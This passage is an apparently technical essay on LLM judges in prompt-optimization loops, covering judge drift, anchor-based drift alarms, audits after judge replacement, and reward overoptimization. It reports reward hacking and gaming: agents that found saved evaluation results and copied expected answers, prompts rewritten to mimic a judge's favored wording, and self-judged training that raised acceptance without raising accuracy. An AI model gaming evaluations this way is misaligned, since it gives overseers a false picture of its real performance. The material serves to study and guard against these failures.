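Suppose the differences between the two passes have a standard deviation of 0.8 marks. The average difference over forty summaries then has a standard error of 0.8/√40, or about 0.13. If the office re-scores those summaries in round five and the average has moved by 0.9, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A move of 0.1 could easily be chance. Two standard errors, or about 0.25 marks, is a reasonable threshold for a single check. The office should also compare the marks summary by summary, because some can rise and others fall while the average stays the same.

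Published figures vary too much to replace this measurement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports test–retest reliability of 0.84 to 0.99 for 14 judges on two benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most repeatable judge on one of the same benchmarks, a Qwen 3 model, reached only 0.56 and gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Repeatability in that study also depended on the criterion. On news summaries, two of the judges were consistent in rating coherence but very inconsistent in rating fluency.

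Noise in a judge's scores matters more when the outputs being compared are close in quality. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, one judge scored 200 cases per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the averages were narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. Successive rounds of a loop also tend to score close together, so noise of this size can obscure the difference between them.

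Averaging several marks for each summary reduces this noise, but it does not correct mistakes the judge makes every time. Yang and colleagues took majority votes over repeated calls to a small Qwen judge on a benchmark of misleading answer pairs. One vote was right 46.3% of the time, three votes 47.5%, and five votes 48.2%. The errors of their Qwen judges had a correlation of at least 0.94 from one call to the next. If the errors had been independent, extra votes would have changed accuracy more, and would have lowered it, because this judge was wrong more often than right.

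### What changes when a judge is replaced

Zhang and Yang's comparison of neighboring model versions is the most detailed test of how replacing a judge affects scores. They used 348 proposals adapted from conference submissions, with reviewers' ratings and a list of verified defects. Forty-eight of these served as anchors: 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 not selected for either property. They used a broader pool to check whether the anchor results held more generally. The judges were three pairs of open-weight models with recorded hashes, and each scoring took place in a fresh context, so only the model version differed within each pair.

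To describe what can change, the researchers write a judge's score for an output x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of x on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the weight that each criterion carries. The offset b is added to every total, and the increasing function g converts the total into a mark. This gives three kinds of change:

- A change in *origin* moves b. Every total rises or falls by the same amount, and the ranking stays intact.
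- A change in *order* alters the balance of w. A judge that starts to care more about novelty will move some proposals past others.
- A loss of *resolution* flattens g, so that good and bad proposals get nearly the same mark.

The three replacements turned out very differently:

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift (standard deviations) | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter, interval includes zero | 0.45 more lenient |
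| Agreement between old and new rankings | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Separation of clean from flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Main kind of change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

The agreement figure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when both versions rank every pair the same way and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Separation is the difference between the average marks of clean and flawed anchors, measured in standard deviations.

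The new Qwen and Gemma judges separated clean from flawed proposals better than the old ones did. Of all six models, Gemma 4's scores also correlated most strongly with the human reviewers' soundness ratings. So even switching to a better judge can make scores from round five incomparable with those from round one.

The new version of Mistral gave the same score in 93% of its proposal reviews, a failure that would have been easy to miss. The parser read all 252 replies, the explanations were specific to each proposal, and the lists of defects still distinguished clean proposals from flawed ones. In a loop with a "keep if no worse" rule, a judge like this would accept almost any revision, because nearly all the scores would tie. On code reviews, the same version gave its most common score only 31% of the time, so the collapse does not apply to the model in general.

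Part of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. When Zhang and Yang had each judge score the pool a second time, 24% of the old Qwen's top 30% changed, as did 38% of the old Mistral's. Beyond this noise, changing the version added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, even though Gemma's average had hardly moved. These figures come from a separate calculation, in which total turnover was 34 to 52%, so they can't be subtracted from those in the table.

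A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than an older one. GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model scored them 0.42 higher than its smaller one. To test whether newer models score differently because they know more about the subject of the proposals, the researchers gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same sheet of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between old and new by only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Sheets of irrelevant facts had about as much effect.

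Yang and colleagues compared neighboring releases of the MiniMax model on three benchmarks with known answers and found no significant change in accuracy in any of the nine comparisons. But two judges can be equally accurate and wrong about different items, so this result doesn't show that their marks are interchangeable.

### Why correcting the average doesn't restore the order

Subtracting a constant corrects a pure change in origin but fails when the weights have changed, as two invented summaries show.

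| | Accuracy | Clarity | Old judge (equal weights) | New judge (75% accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Summary B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.25 |

The new judge ranks A above B, reversing the old judge's order. Subtracting a constant from the old marks or stretching their scale can't reproduce this reversal, because any conversion in which a higher old mark gives a higher new mark leaves B ahead. A more complex conversion wouldn't help either, because the old mark no longer contains the separate assessments that the new judge weighs differently. If B's clarity were 8, for example, both summaries would have an old mark of 6.0, and no formula based only on that mark could return 7 for one and 5 for the other.

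Zhang and Yang's data fit this account. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on those they rated highest. These opposite shifts nearly cancel, which is why the average looked stable. Even a straight-line conversion fitted to the entire pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals had moved, for both Gemma and Qwen.

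Fitting the conversion to only a few anchors can increase the average gap. Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope, and the fitted line increased its average gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Qwen's average gap was easier to reduce, and a line fitted to 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed about 80% of it.

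### An alarm for judge drift

The office could re-score a few labeled summaries every round and check whether the scores have shifted. Li's anchor test does this with a known false-alarm rate. It was designed for companies that monitor a running product, but the part that checks the judge can be used in a loop without modification.

1. Label the anchors. Before monitoring starts, people rate a fixed set of outputs on each of R criteria. Li's main experiment used 200 anchors and five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. All scores and labels run from 0 to 1.
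2. Measure the starting gap. The original judge scores every anchor. If y is the judge's score and h is the human label, the *rescaled gap* is g = (y − h + 1)/2. A value of 0.5 means that the judge and the human agree, and a higher value means that the judge is more generous. The average gap for each criterion, q₀, is the baseline. A judge that was generous from the start has a high baseline and does not set off the alarm.
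3. Keep re-scoring. After every fifth new output, the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random.
4. Place two bets per criterion. Each bet is a running total that starts at 1. For every re-scored anchor, the program multiplies one total by 1 + λ(g − q₀), which grows if the judge has become more lenient. It multiplies the other by 1 + λ(q₀ − g), which grows if the judge has become stricter. The stake λ depends only on earlier gaps, and a cap keeps the totals from going below zero.
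5. Raise the alarm when any total reaches 2R/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the office will tolerate.

If the judge has not changed, its gaps average q₀, so the multipliers average 1 and every bet is fair, meaning that no stake can produce an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, a fair total that starts at 1 has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching a value β. Each of the 2R totals therefore has at most an α/(2R) chance of ever reaching the threshold of 2R/α, and the chance that any of them does is at most α. With five criteria and α = 0.05, the threshold is 10/0.05 = 200. Li's experiments used α = 0.1, which gives 100.

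The office's drift of 0.9 marks is a tenth of the range on a scale from 1 to 10, so it moves the rescaled gap by 0.05. If every anchor showed this shift on one criterion and λ were 1, each re-scoring would multiply the leniency total by 1.05, and the total would pass 200 at the 109th anchor. Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, so the total grows more slowly.

### Deciding whether the system or the judge drifted

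In a running product, a second set of bets watches the scores of new outputs and raises an alarm when quality appears to fall. Li combines the two alarms using a *guard window* of W outputs:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or no more than W outputs after the product alarm, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not follow within W outputs, the verdict is "system".

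When both the product and the judge have changed, the correct verdict under this rule is "judge", because a product alarm means little when it is based on a changed judge's marks. The window is needed because a stricter judge lowers the marks of new outputs as well as anchors, and the product alarm may go off before the judge alarm.

Li tested the method on recorded scores, changing the judge after output 300 in a stream of 1,200. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchor alarm detected the replacement in all 60 runs on general assistant answers, typically about 500 outputs later, and in 50 of 60 runs on a dataset of summaries. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring after every twentieth output, the alarm detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

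In another test, the model stayed the same but was prompted to mark more strictly. With a guard window of 300, the rule correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers to the judge and wrongly attributed the other ten to the product. With a window of 50, it got 91 right. On summaries, where the strict prompt lowered marks further, it got all 120 right with the window of 300.

The strict-prompt test is better evidence that the rule can distinguish the two causes. In the replacement test, the new judge was more lenient, which could not have set off the product alarm because that alarm responds only to falling scores. For the office, a judge that becomes more lenient is the greater danger because its higher marks look like progress. The office also deliberately changes its strategy every round, so it expects the marks of new summaries to move and can rely on the anchor alarm alone.

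### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

Running a standard significance test after every re-scoring is simpler than the betting method, but it raised far more false alarms when Li tried it on the same anchor scores. Li used a *z-test*, which compares a recent average with the baseline, and raised the alarm whenever the p-value fell below 5%. This gave a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams, compared with 3% for the betting method. In 16 of the 60 streams with a change, the alarm came before the change.

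The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, run at a time chosen in advance. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first alarm raises the probability of a false alarm, because every test can produce one. With 20 independent tests of an unchanged judge, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Successive rolling windows overlap, so the probability grows more slowly when they are used, but it keeps growing as long as testing continues. Re-scoring one anchor after every fifth output gives 240 tests in a stream of 1,200 outputs.

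The betting threshold avoids the problem because Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often someone checks the total. But the betting method is slower. When the z-test detected the lenient replacement, it typically took 130 outputs, compared with 498 for the betting method. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, a classical method for detecting change, after calibrating its threshold on streams without drift. It kept false alarms to 8%, but on assistant answers it detected the lenient replacement only 8% of the time.

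An office that checks its anchors once in each of five rounds has a milder version of the problem. It could use the betting method, or divide the 5% by five and test each round at 1%.

### After a detected change

Once the anchors show a change, the office should stop accepting revisions and compare every part of the judge with the record. If a colleague has edited the rubric, putting the old file back restores the judge, and only the rounds marked with the edited rubric need new marks. If the provider has replaced the model, the old judge may no longer be available, and the office has to find out how the new one behaves.

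Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls for this purpose. It uses anchors from the same kind of work, including some known to be clean and some known to be flawed, and asks three questions in order:

| Question | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half the marks on one value, or separation of clean from flawed below 0.30 | Do not use the new judge |
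| Has the order changed? | Old and new rankings agree less than either judge agrees with itself on a second pass | Re-score, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors land on the other side of the pass mark | Correct the marks using the anchors |

The resolution question needs both of its triggers, which are separation and the share of marks on one value. When the researchers redrew their anchors at random, the separation trigger caught the collapsed Mistral judge only 51% of the time because the judge's separation was so close to the 0.30 threshold. Its share of marks on one value was far from the limit. About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a judge that worked normally.

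The thresholds have had little independent testing. Zhang and Yang set them by convention and formally recorded them only after seeing much of their data. They then applied two thresholds, the separation and pass-mark triggers, to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, and the result for both pairs was to correct the marks. On a larger set of proposals, the correction reduced pass-mark disagreements between the two GPT versions from 33% to 19%.

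The order question would have had a different answer. On the anchors, the two GPT versions agreed with each other at 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 at which each agreed with itself. All three open-weight pairs failed the same check, including Qwen, whose change was mostly in origin. Re-scoring would therefore have been necessary for every pair with the required data. A loop compares strategies whose averages are close together, so re-scoring is the sensible default after any replacement of the judge.

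To re-score, the office takes the stored summaries from every round and has one judge mark them all. Forty summaries from the start and forty from each of five rounds make 240 summaries, which takes 240 calls, or 480 if the judge marks each one twice. The calls should run in random order, each in a fresh context, with no sign of which round a summary came from. The generator doesn't have to run again, which is the main reason to keep every output and not just its mark.

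In the office's example, re-scoring would reduce the recorded gain from 1.2 marks to 0.6 under the changed judge, or to 0.3 under the original judge if it is still available. Both figures exclude drift but are still larger than the real improvement of 0.1.

Re-scoring corrects the marks but doesn't undo the decisions the loop based on the old ones, or the later revisions that built on those decisions. If the new marks reverse an acceptance in round three, the office can return to the strategy from round two and continue from there. It should also re-score the drafts that the loop rejected, since one of them may have been better than the strategy the loop kept instead.

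### What anchors can miss

Anchors show only how the judge treats similar outputs. Between the two GPT versions, scores shifted by an average of 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the broader pool. The versions disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool about whether the output met the pass mark. With Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. An audit that used only code reviews would have passed the Mistral judge that collapsed on research proposals.

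This is especially a problem in a loop, because a loop is meant to change the outputs. Suppose that by round five every summary contains a table of caveats, and a model update makes the judge more generous toward tables. If none of the anchors has a table, their marks will not change. To reduce this risk, the office can have engineers label some summaries from each round and add them as new anchors with their own baseline. Li also notes that pooling anchors from all topics makes it harder to detect a change that affects only one topic, and that if the engineers' own standards change, the old labels stop being a good reference even though the test still runs.

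Stability is also no evidence that the marks are right. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which two local models score every response three times, reports the consistency of those scores separately from their agreement with human ratings. The most repeatable judge in *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.98 on one benchmark of paired answers, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 37% of cases. Its hash would match and its anchor scores would hold steady while it made the same mistake in every round.

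## How a strategy comes to fit the judge instead of the task

Suppose the office's reviser drafts ten new strategies and the acceptance rule keeps the one with the highest judge score. A draft can score high because its summaries are better or because the judge overrates them. The rule uses only the score, so it can't distinguish between these reasons, and the winner tends to be both better and more overrated than the average draft. This would happen even if the drafts came from someone who had never seen the judge.

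Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and judge error vary independently and both follow a bell curve:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 marks across drafts and judge error 0.3, quality accounts for 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, of the variance in scores. A draft that scores 0.5 marks above average is likely to be about 0.32 marks better than average and overrated by 0.18. The judge would repeat this error on a second reading. Luck in a single run widens the gap between score and quality further.

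In this simple case, quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the judge's errors are worse among the outputs that a longer search finds.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A constant error doesn't change how the strategies rank, so it matters only if the office uses a fixed target, such as stopping when the average reaches 7.

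Errors that depend on the report also cancel, as long as both strategies are tested on the same reports. If the judge overrates every summary of a bridge inspection by a full mark, S and S′ both get the extra mark.

The judge's harmful errors are those that vary with something the reviser can change. Suppose the judge adds 0.4 marks to any summary that ends with a sentence about limitations, whether or not the sentence is correct. Half of the first summaries end that way, so the average error is 0.2. The reviser then adds "end with a sentence about limitations" to the strategy. Now every summary gets the bonus, and the average error is 0.4. That line would account for all the overfitting in the office's earlier figures, although it looks like sensible advice.

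### Five possible outputs

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi gives a small example of a generator that can produce only five outputs. A flawed judge scores each output from 0 to 1, and the output's true reward, or task quality, is on the same scale.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Judge score | Judge error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
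| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

On ordinary outputs, this judge looks good. It ranks a, b and c correctly, and its average error, weighted by how often each output occurs, is about −0.01. Someone who checked 25 ordinary outputs by hand would have a 36% chance of seeing neither d nor e.

The search method is *best-of-n*: draw n outputs and return the one with the highest judge score. The table lists the outputs in the judge's order, so the chance of returning a particular output is easy to calculate. Let F be the total probability of that output and everything above it in the table, and let F′ be the total without it. The chance that the best of n draws is that output is

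Fⁿ − F′ⁿ

For c with eight draws, this is 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or about 55%. Multiplying each output's chance by its scores gives the averages:

| Draws (n) | Average judge score | Average true reward | Average judge error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | +0.10 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | +0.58 |

With up to eight draws, the search mostly replaces a and b with c, which is a real improvement. With 64 draws, the chance of drawing d or e at least once rises to 93%, and the judge scores both above c. True reward therefore falls by almost half while the judge score keeps rising. With still more draws, the search picks e nearly every time, and true reward approaches 0.10.

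The shape of this curve depends on which output the judge scores wrongly. Wahi also tries a judge that gives 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of the ordinary output. With that judge, true reward falls from the start.

The example models selection among outputs, not prompt rewriting. Wahi includes a rough stand-in for prompts, a method that can shift the probabilities only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. With the judge in the table, this method ended at a true reward of 0.60 and never concentrated on e. With the judge that overrates a, it ended at a true reward of 0.04 and a judge score of 0.87. Limiting the method helped only when the limits kept it from exploiting the judge's flaw.

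### The same curve in trained models

Gao and colleagues had already measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the people with a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a generator against one of the smaller models, which stayed fixed, and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

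Gao and colleagues describe the fall in terms of how far the generator's behavior has moved. Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written d here. To calculate it, take an output from the changed generator, divide its new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over many outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. With s = √d, the gain in gold score follows

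- s(α − βs) for best-of-n
- s(α − β ln s) for reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights

The constants α and β depend on the judge. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at s = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger judges and more training data gave a higher gold score. A larger generator started out better but did not exploit the judge more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so the distance d is not a fair way to compare the two methods. The experiments do not account for any difference between the gold model and what people want.

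*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train a generator directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for quality, and the reinforcement-learning formula fit them well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting the training objective for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

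Quality does not always rise and then fall. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the judge's errors.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling that depends on both the distance moved and the number of comparisons, C, behind the judge:

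gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of d and ln(1 + 2pC))

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once d exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the ceiling and risks favoring the judge's errors. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by less than 40%.

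Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score achievable with each judge closely followed the square root of ln C, although ln C itself fit about equally well for the smallest judge.

The same mechanism applies to the office: a fixed judge is a useful guide at first but later becomes misleading. None of these formulas can give the office a number, though, because its judge is a general-purpose model with no known count of relevant comparisons, and rewriting a strategy is neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning.

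### What a small change in behavior guarantees

The distance d does provide one guarantee that holds for any method, including prompt rewriting. Wahi derives it from standard results:

change in average judge error ≤ M √(d/2)

M is the width of the range that contains all the judge's errors. If the judge is never more than two marks too generous or two marks too strict, M is 4. d is the distance between the outputs under the new strategy and those under the starting strategy, averaged over the reports.

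The proof has two steps. When the probabilities of the outputs change, the average of any quantity changes by at most its range times the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of outputs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(d/2).

If d is 0.02 and M is 4, the average error can grow by at most 0.4 marks. The guarantee is weak for larger changes. In the five-output example, M is 1.0 and best-of-8 has a d of at most 1.20, so the bound on the error's growth is 0.78, but the error grew by 0.10. For best-of-64, the bound is 1.26, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of errors. The bound also doesn't show whether the outputs got better.

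A limit on the number of edited words does not limit d. The three-word instruction "answer in French" makes outputs common that were almost impossible before, and d depends on the ratio of their new probability to their old one. A page of rules that the generator already followed might change almost nothing. Limits on the number of edits are looser still, because one edit can replace a long passage, and two edits in each of twenty rounds add up to forty. Measuring d requires the probabilities of whole outputs, which many hosted models don't provide. The office has to look at the outputs to find out what an edit does.

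### Adopting the judge's wording, length and tone

The clearest case of a strategy fitted to a judge's vocabulary comes from a production loop that Wahi ran on document reviews. For each contract clause, a human reviewer had recorded a decision and the reason for it. An agent reviewed the same clause, and a language-model judge decided whether the agent's reason matched the human's.

That kind of judge could be too literal. In one case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent argued that the contractor couldn't control the outcome, while the reviewer argued that this was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The judge failed the agent because the agent's explanation lacked an expected phrase.

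The optimizer then rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's favored terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Wahi attributes the entire gain to the vocabulary. That may be slightly too strong, because precision measures which clauses the agent flagged, not how well it explained them. Some explanations that now passed may also have been correct all along, as in the revenue case. Even so, an office would have been wrong to read the rise as better contract review. The result comes from one author's field report, which measured each pass rate in a single run and used models from only one proprietary family. It shows that this can happen in a working system, but not how often.

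Code that looks polished can earn marks in the same way. In Wahi's code-quality tests, one program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash under load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge described another program's error handling as defensive, although the program contained passwords and silently discarded every error. A strategy that asks for tidy names and confident comments could score well with this judge without making a program any safer.

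Length is a subtler problem because longer answers often are better. Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were better in all of a judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They saw optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In the office's loop, the comment "add more detail" might be right in round one but wrong in round five, when the summaries are already full.

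### Writing test cases into the strategy

The reviser has to read failed cases to diagnose them, and the most direct way to fix one is to put its answer in the strategy. For example, the reviser might add "The harbor report tested six beams", which helps with only that report, instead of "Give the sample size for every result", which can help with any report.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes a system in which this risk is especially high. The system evolves guidelines that help people write complete prompts. During the search, a model stands in for the person and sees the reference answer, because a real user would know roughly what they wanted. A guideline could therefore score well by leading this model to paste the answer into the prompt.

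To prevent this, Richter and colleagues split the answer into short character sequences, remove those already in the user's question, and measure what share of the rest appears in the prompt. The system discards prompts with too much overlap. But the overlap stays low if a prompt rephrases the answer or gives away only the last line of a long solution, so the researchers also tell the writing model not to copy or rephrase the answer, and reject prompts with phrases such as "The final answer is 42."

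*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) gives its reviser every failure, every success and every validation item, and relies on a written warning to use them for diagnosis and not as examples. Because the reviser can read the validation items, they are not held out, and a good score on them is weaker evidence of general improvement.

Memorized rules can be hard to recognize because useful rules are often specific too. Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length. A limit taken from a professional standard will still be right when every test case is replaced, but one the optimizer chose because three failing contracts happened to exceed it may not be. The two rules can have identical wording, so a reader needs to know where the number came from.

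Fitting the cases can produce a large apparent gain. In Wahi's code-quality loop, the model being steered was a rater, and the optimizer tuned the rater's prompt on 15 codebases until its scores exactly matched the human scores on 80% of them. On all 54 codebases, agreement was only 51.9%. If the prompt kept its 80% on the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39. Part of that drop may be due to the labels for those 39, which a model supplied.

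A strategy can also tell the generator where to find answers instead of containing them. Wahi's automatic checks rejected three revisions that told an agent to read files or run commands. In earlier runs without such controls, agents found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers without being told to. They passed all 47 cases of a contract suite, compared with 68.1% without tools or access to the saved files.

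### Exploiting criteria that the judge leaves out

When a judge doesn't check a requirement, a strategy can sacrifice it without lowering its score. The *PrefPO* project looked for this in prompts that automatic optimizers had rewritten for a hard set of instruction-following tasks. In one task, the original prompt asked for at least 50 sentences. TextGrad, an optimizer that revises prompts using written criticism, changed this to exactly 65. Other rewrites lowered a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that the user never mentioned.

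These changes make sense if the only aim is to pass. A generator that aims for 65 sentences can miscount by several and still reach 50. But the user gets a longer text than necessary, and the checks for the original constraints don't penalize the extra length.

A language model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this kind of manipulation and 37% of those from PrefPO's own optimizer. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts, so these percentages are probably too high. The comparison between optimizers is more informative, although no person checked the flags. Each rewritten prompt served a single task, so these prompts are not shared strategies like the office's.

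A badly chosen measure can have the same effect as a missing criterion. Wahi scored quotations from contracts by dividing the number of distinct words shared with the reference passage by the number of distinct words in the two passages combined, with a passing score of 0.50. If the reference has 40 distinct words and the agent quotes only the 15 that matter, the quotation scores 15/40, or 0.375, and fails. An instruction to quote the entire clause would raise the pass rate, even though human readers had judged the shorter quotations correct.

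### Following wrong reference labels

A judge that applies its reference answers perfectly will still lead the loop in the wrong direction if those answers are wrong. This is how the flipped labels in Wahi's pipeline, mentioned earlier, made an agent lose its correct rules. The code that imported human reviews searched each record for a particular piece of text and labeled the clause compliant if that text was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

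One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the import code had labeled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked the report as a false alarm. The optimizer treated this as an error to correct and removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. This improved the agent's score while making it worse at its job.

An acceptance rule can stop such a deletion only if other, correctly labeled cases depend on the deleted rules, and a small suite may have none. New cases may not expose the problem either, because the same import code would mislabel them the same way. Like the vocabulary case, this is a single incident from one author's production system, but the mechanism is simple enough that it could occur in any loop with reference labels.

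The office could make a similar mistake by using last year's approved summaries as reference answers. If those summaries regularly left out a safety caveat, the judge might penalize any summary that included it, and the reviser would eventually instruct the generator to leave it out.

### What changes when the gain is stored in text

One bad line in the office's instructions affects every new summary until someone removes it. Later revisions build on that line, and the acceptance rule rejects attempts to remove it because they lower the judge score.

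Stored text can also make other methods more dangerous. In the five-output example, d and e together make up 4% of ordinary outputs, and best-of-8 returns one of them 28% of the time. If a line in the strategy raised their share to 20%, best-of-8 would return one 83% of the time. Wahi notes that if a developer then trained a model on the selected outputs, the flaw would pass into its weights, where no one could simply delete it.

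Reading the strategy and restoring an old version helps most with obvious flaws. An engineer would probably notice a line about the harbor report, or that all the tax rules had disappeared. Reading helps less when a flawed line looks plausible. Over about fifty rounds of Wahi's loops, six revisions passed the approving model's review but lowered the pass rate when the system ran them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

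The loop caught those six because their scores fell. A revision that exploits the judge raises the score, so it would pass the same check. Rolling back once someone discovers the problem restores the old instructions, but the engineers may already have relied on the summaries written in the meantime.

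## What experiments with fixed judges have found

Experiments so far disagree about how often loops overfit to their judges. Most ran a loop against one judge and then measured the outputs by a standard the loop had not used. Only one experiment rewrote a reusable strategy, as the summarizing office does. The others revised individual answers or trained the generator's weights, so their results apply to the office only by analogy.

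### Essays marked by a judge with a memory

In the 2024 experiment on college application essays, Pan and colleagues used one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, as both author and judge. The loop started from 23 human-written essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and gave an overall score and advice. The author then rewrote the essay.

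Three kinds of evaluator scored the essays using the same rubric. The *online judge* ran inside the loop and had earlier drafts and comments in its prompt. The *offline judge* was the same model, but it saw one essay at a time and gave the loop no feedback. The human raters were native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay, and no rater saw more than one version of it.

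With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The online judge's marks then climbed well above the human ones and leveled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of marks kept rising. On the other three, the human marks stopped improving after one rewrite or got worse in the last few rounds.

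The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human ones, which suggests that the essays alone did not lead the model to overrate them. The online judge gave the same essays higher marks because of the other material in its prompt. Most of the inflation in this experiment was therefore judge drift, which a stateless judge would have avoided.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds, which made four conditions with 23 essays each. When both saw the same number of rounds, the online judge's marks clearly exceeded the human ones, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Less history overall can't explain this, because these conditions included more of it than the one where both saw one round. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model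 reading the same history are misled in the same ways. But 23 essays per condition are too few to show that the gap disappeared, and a significant result in one condition and not in another doesn't prove that the conditions differ.

With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human marks rose in the later rounds. The author and the judge were upgraded together, so it is unclear which upgrade helped.

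A different group, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), studied harm outside the stated goal in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. They give the example of an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. This is another case of a criterion missing from the score. They also argue that tests on a fixed dataset miss this kind of effect, because the model's outputs change what it reads next. The office has less reason to worry about this, because its forty reports don't change in response to the summaries.

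### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A program can check answers to school arithmetic, so arithmetic shows judge error more clearly than essays do. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on word problems from the GSM8K collection. The model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct one. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou used the answer key only to check the results.

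After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%. The share of correct answers was 21% before training and 20% after. In a five-round run tested on 128 problems, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

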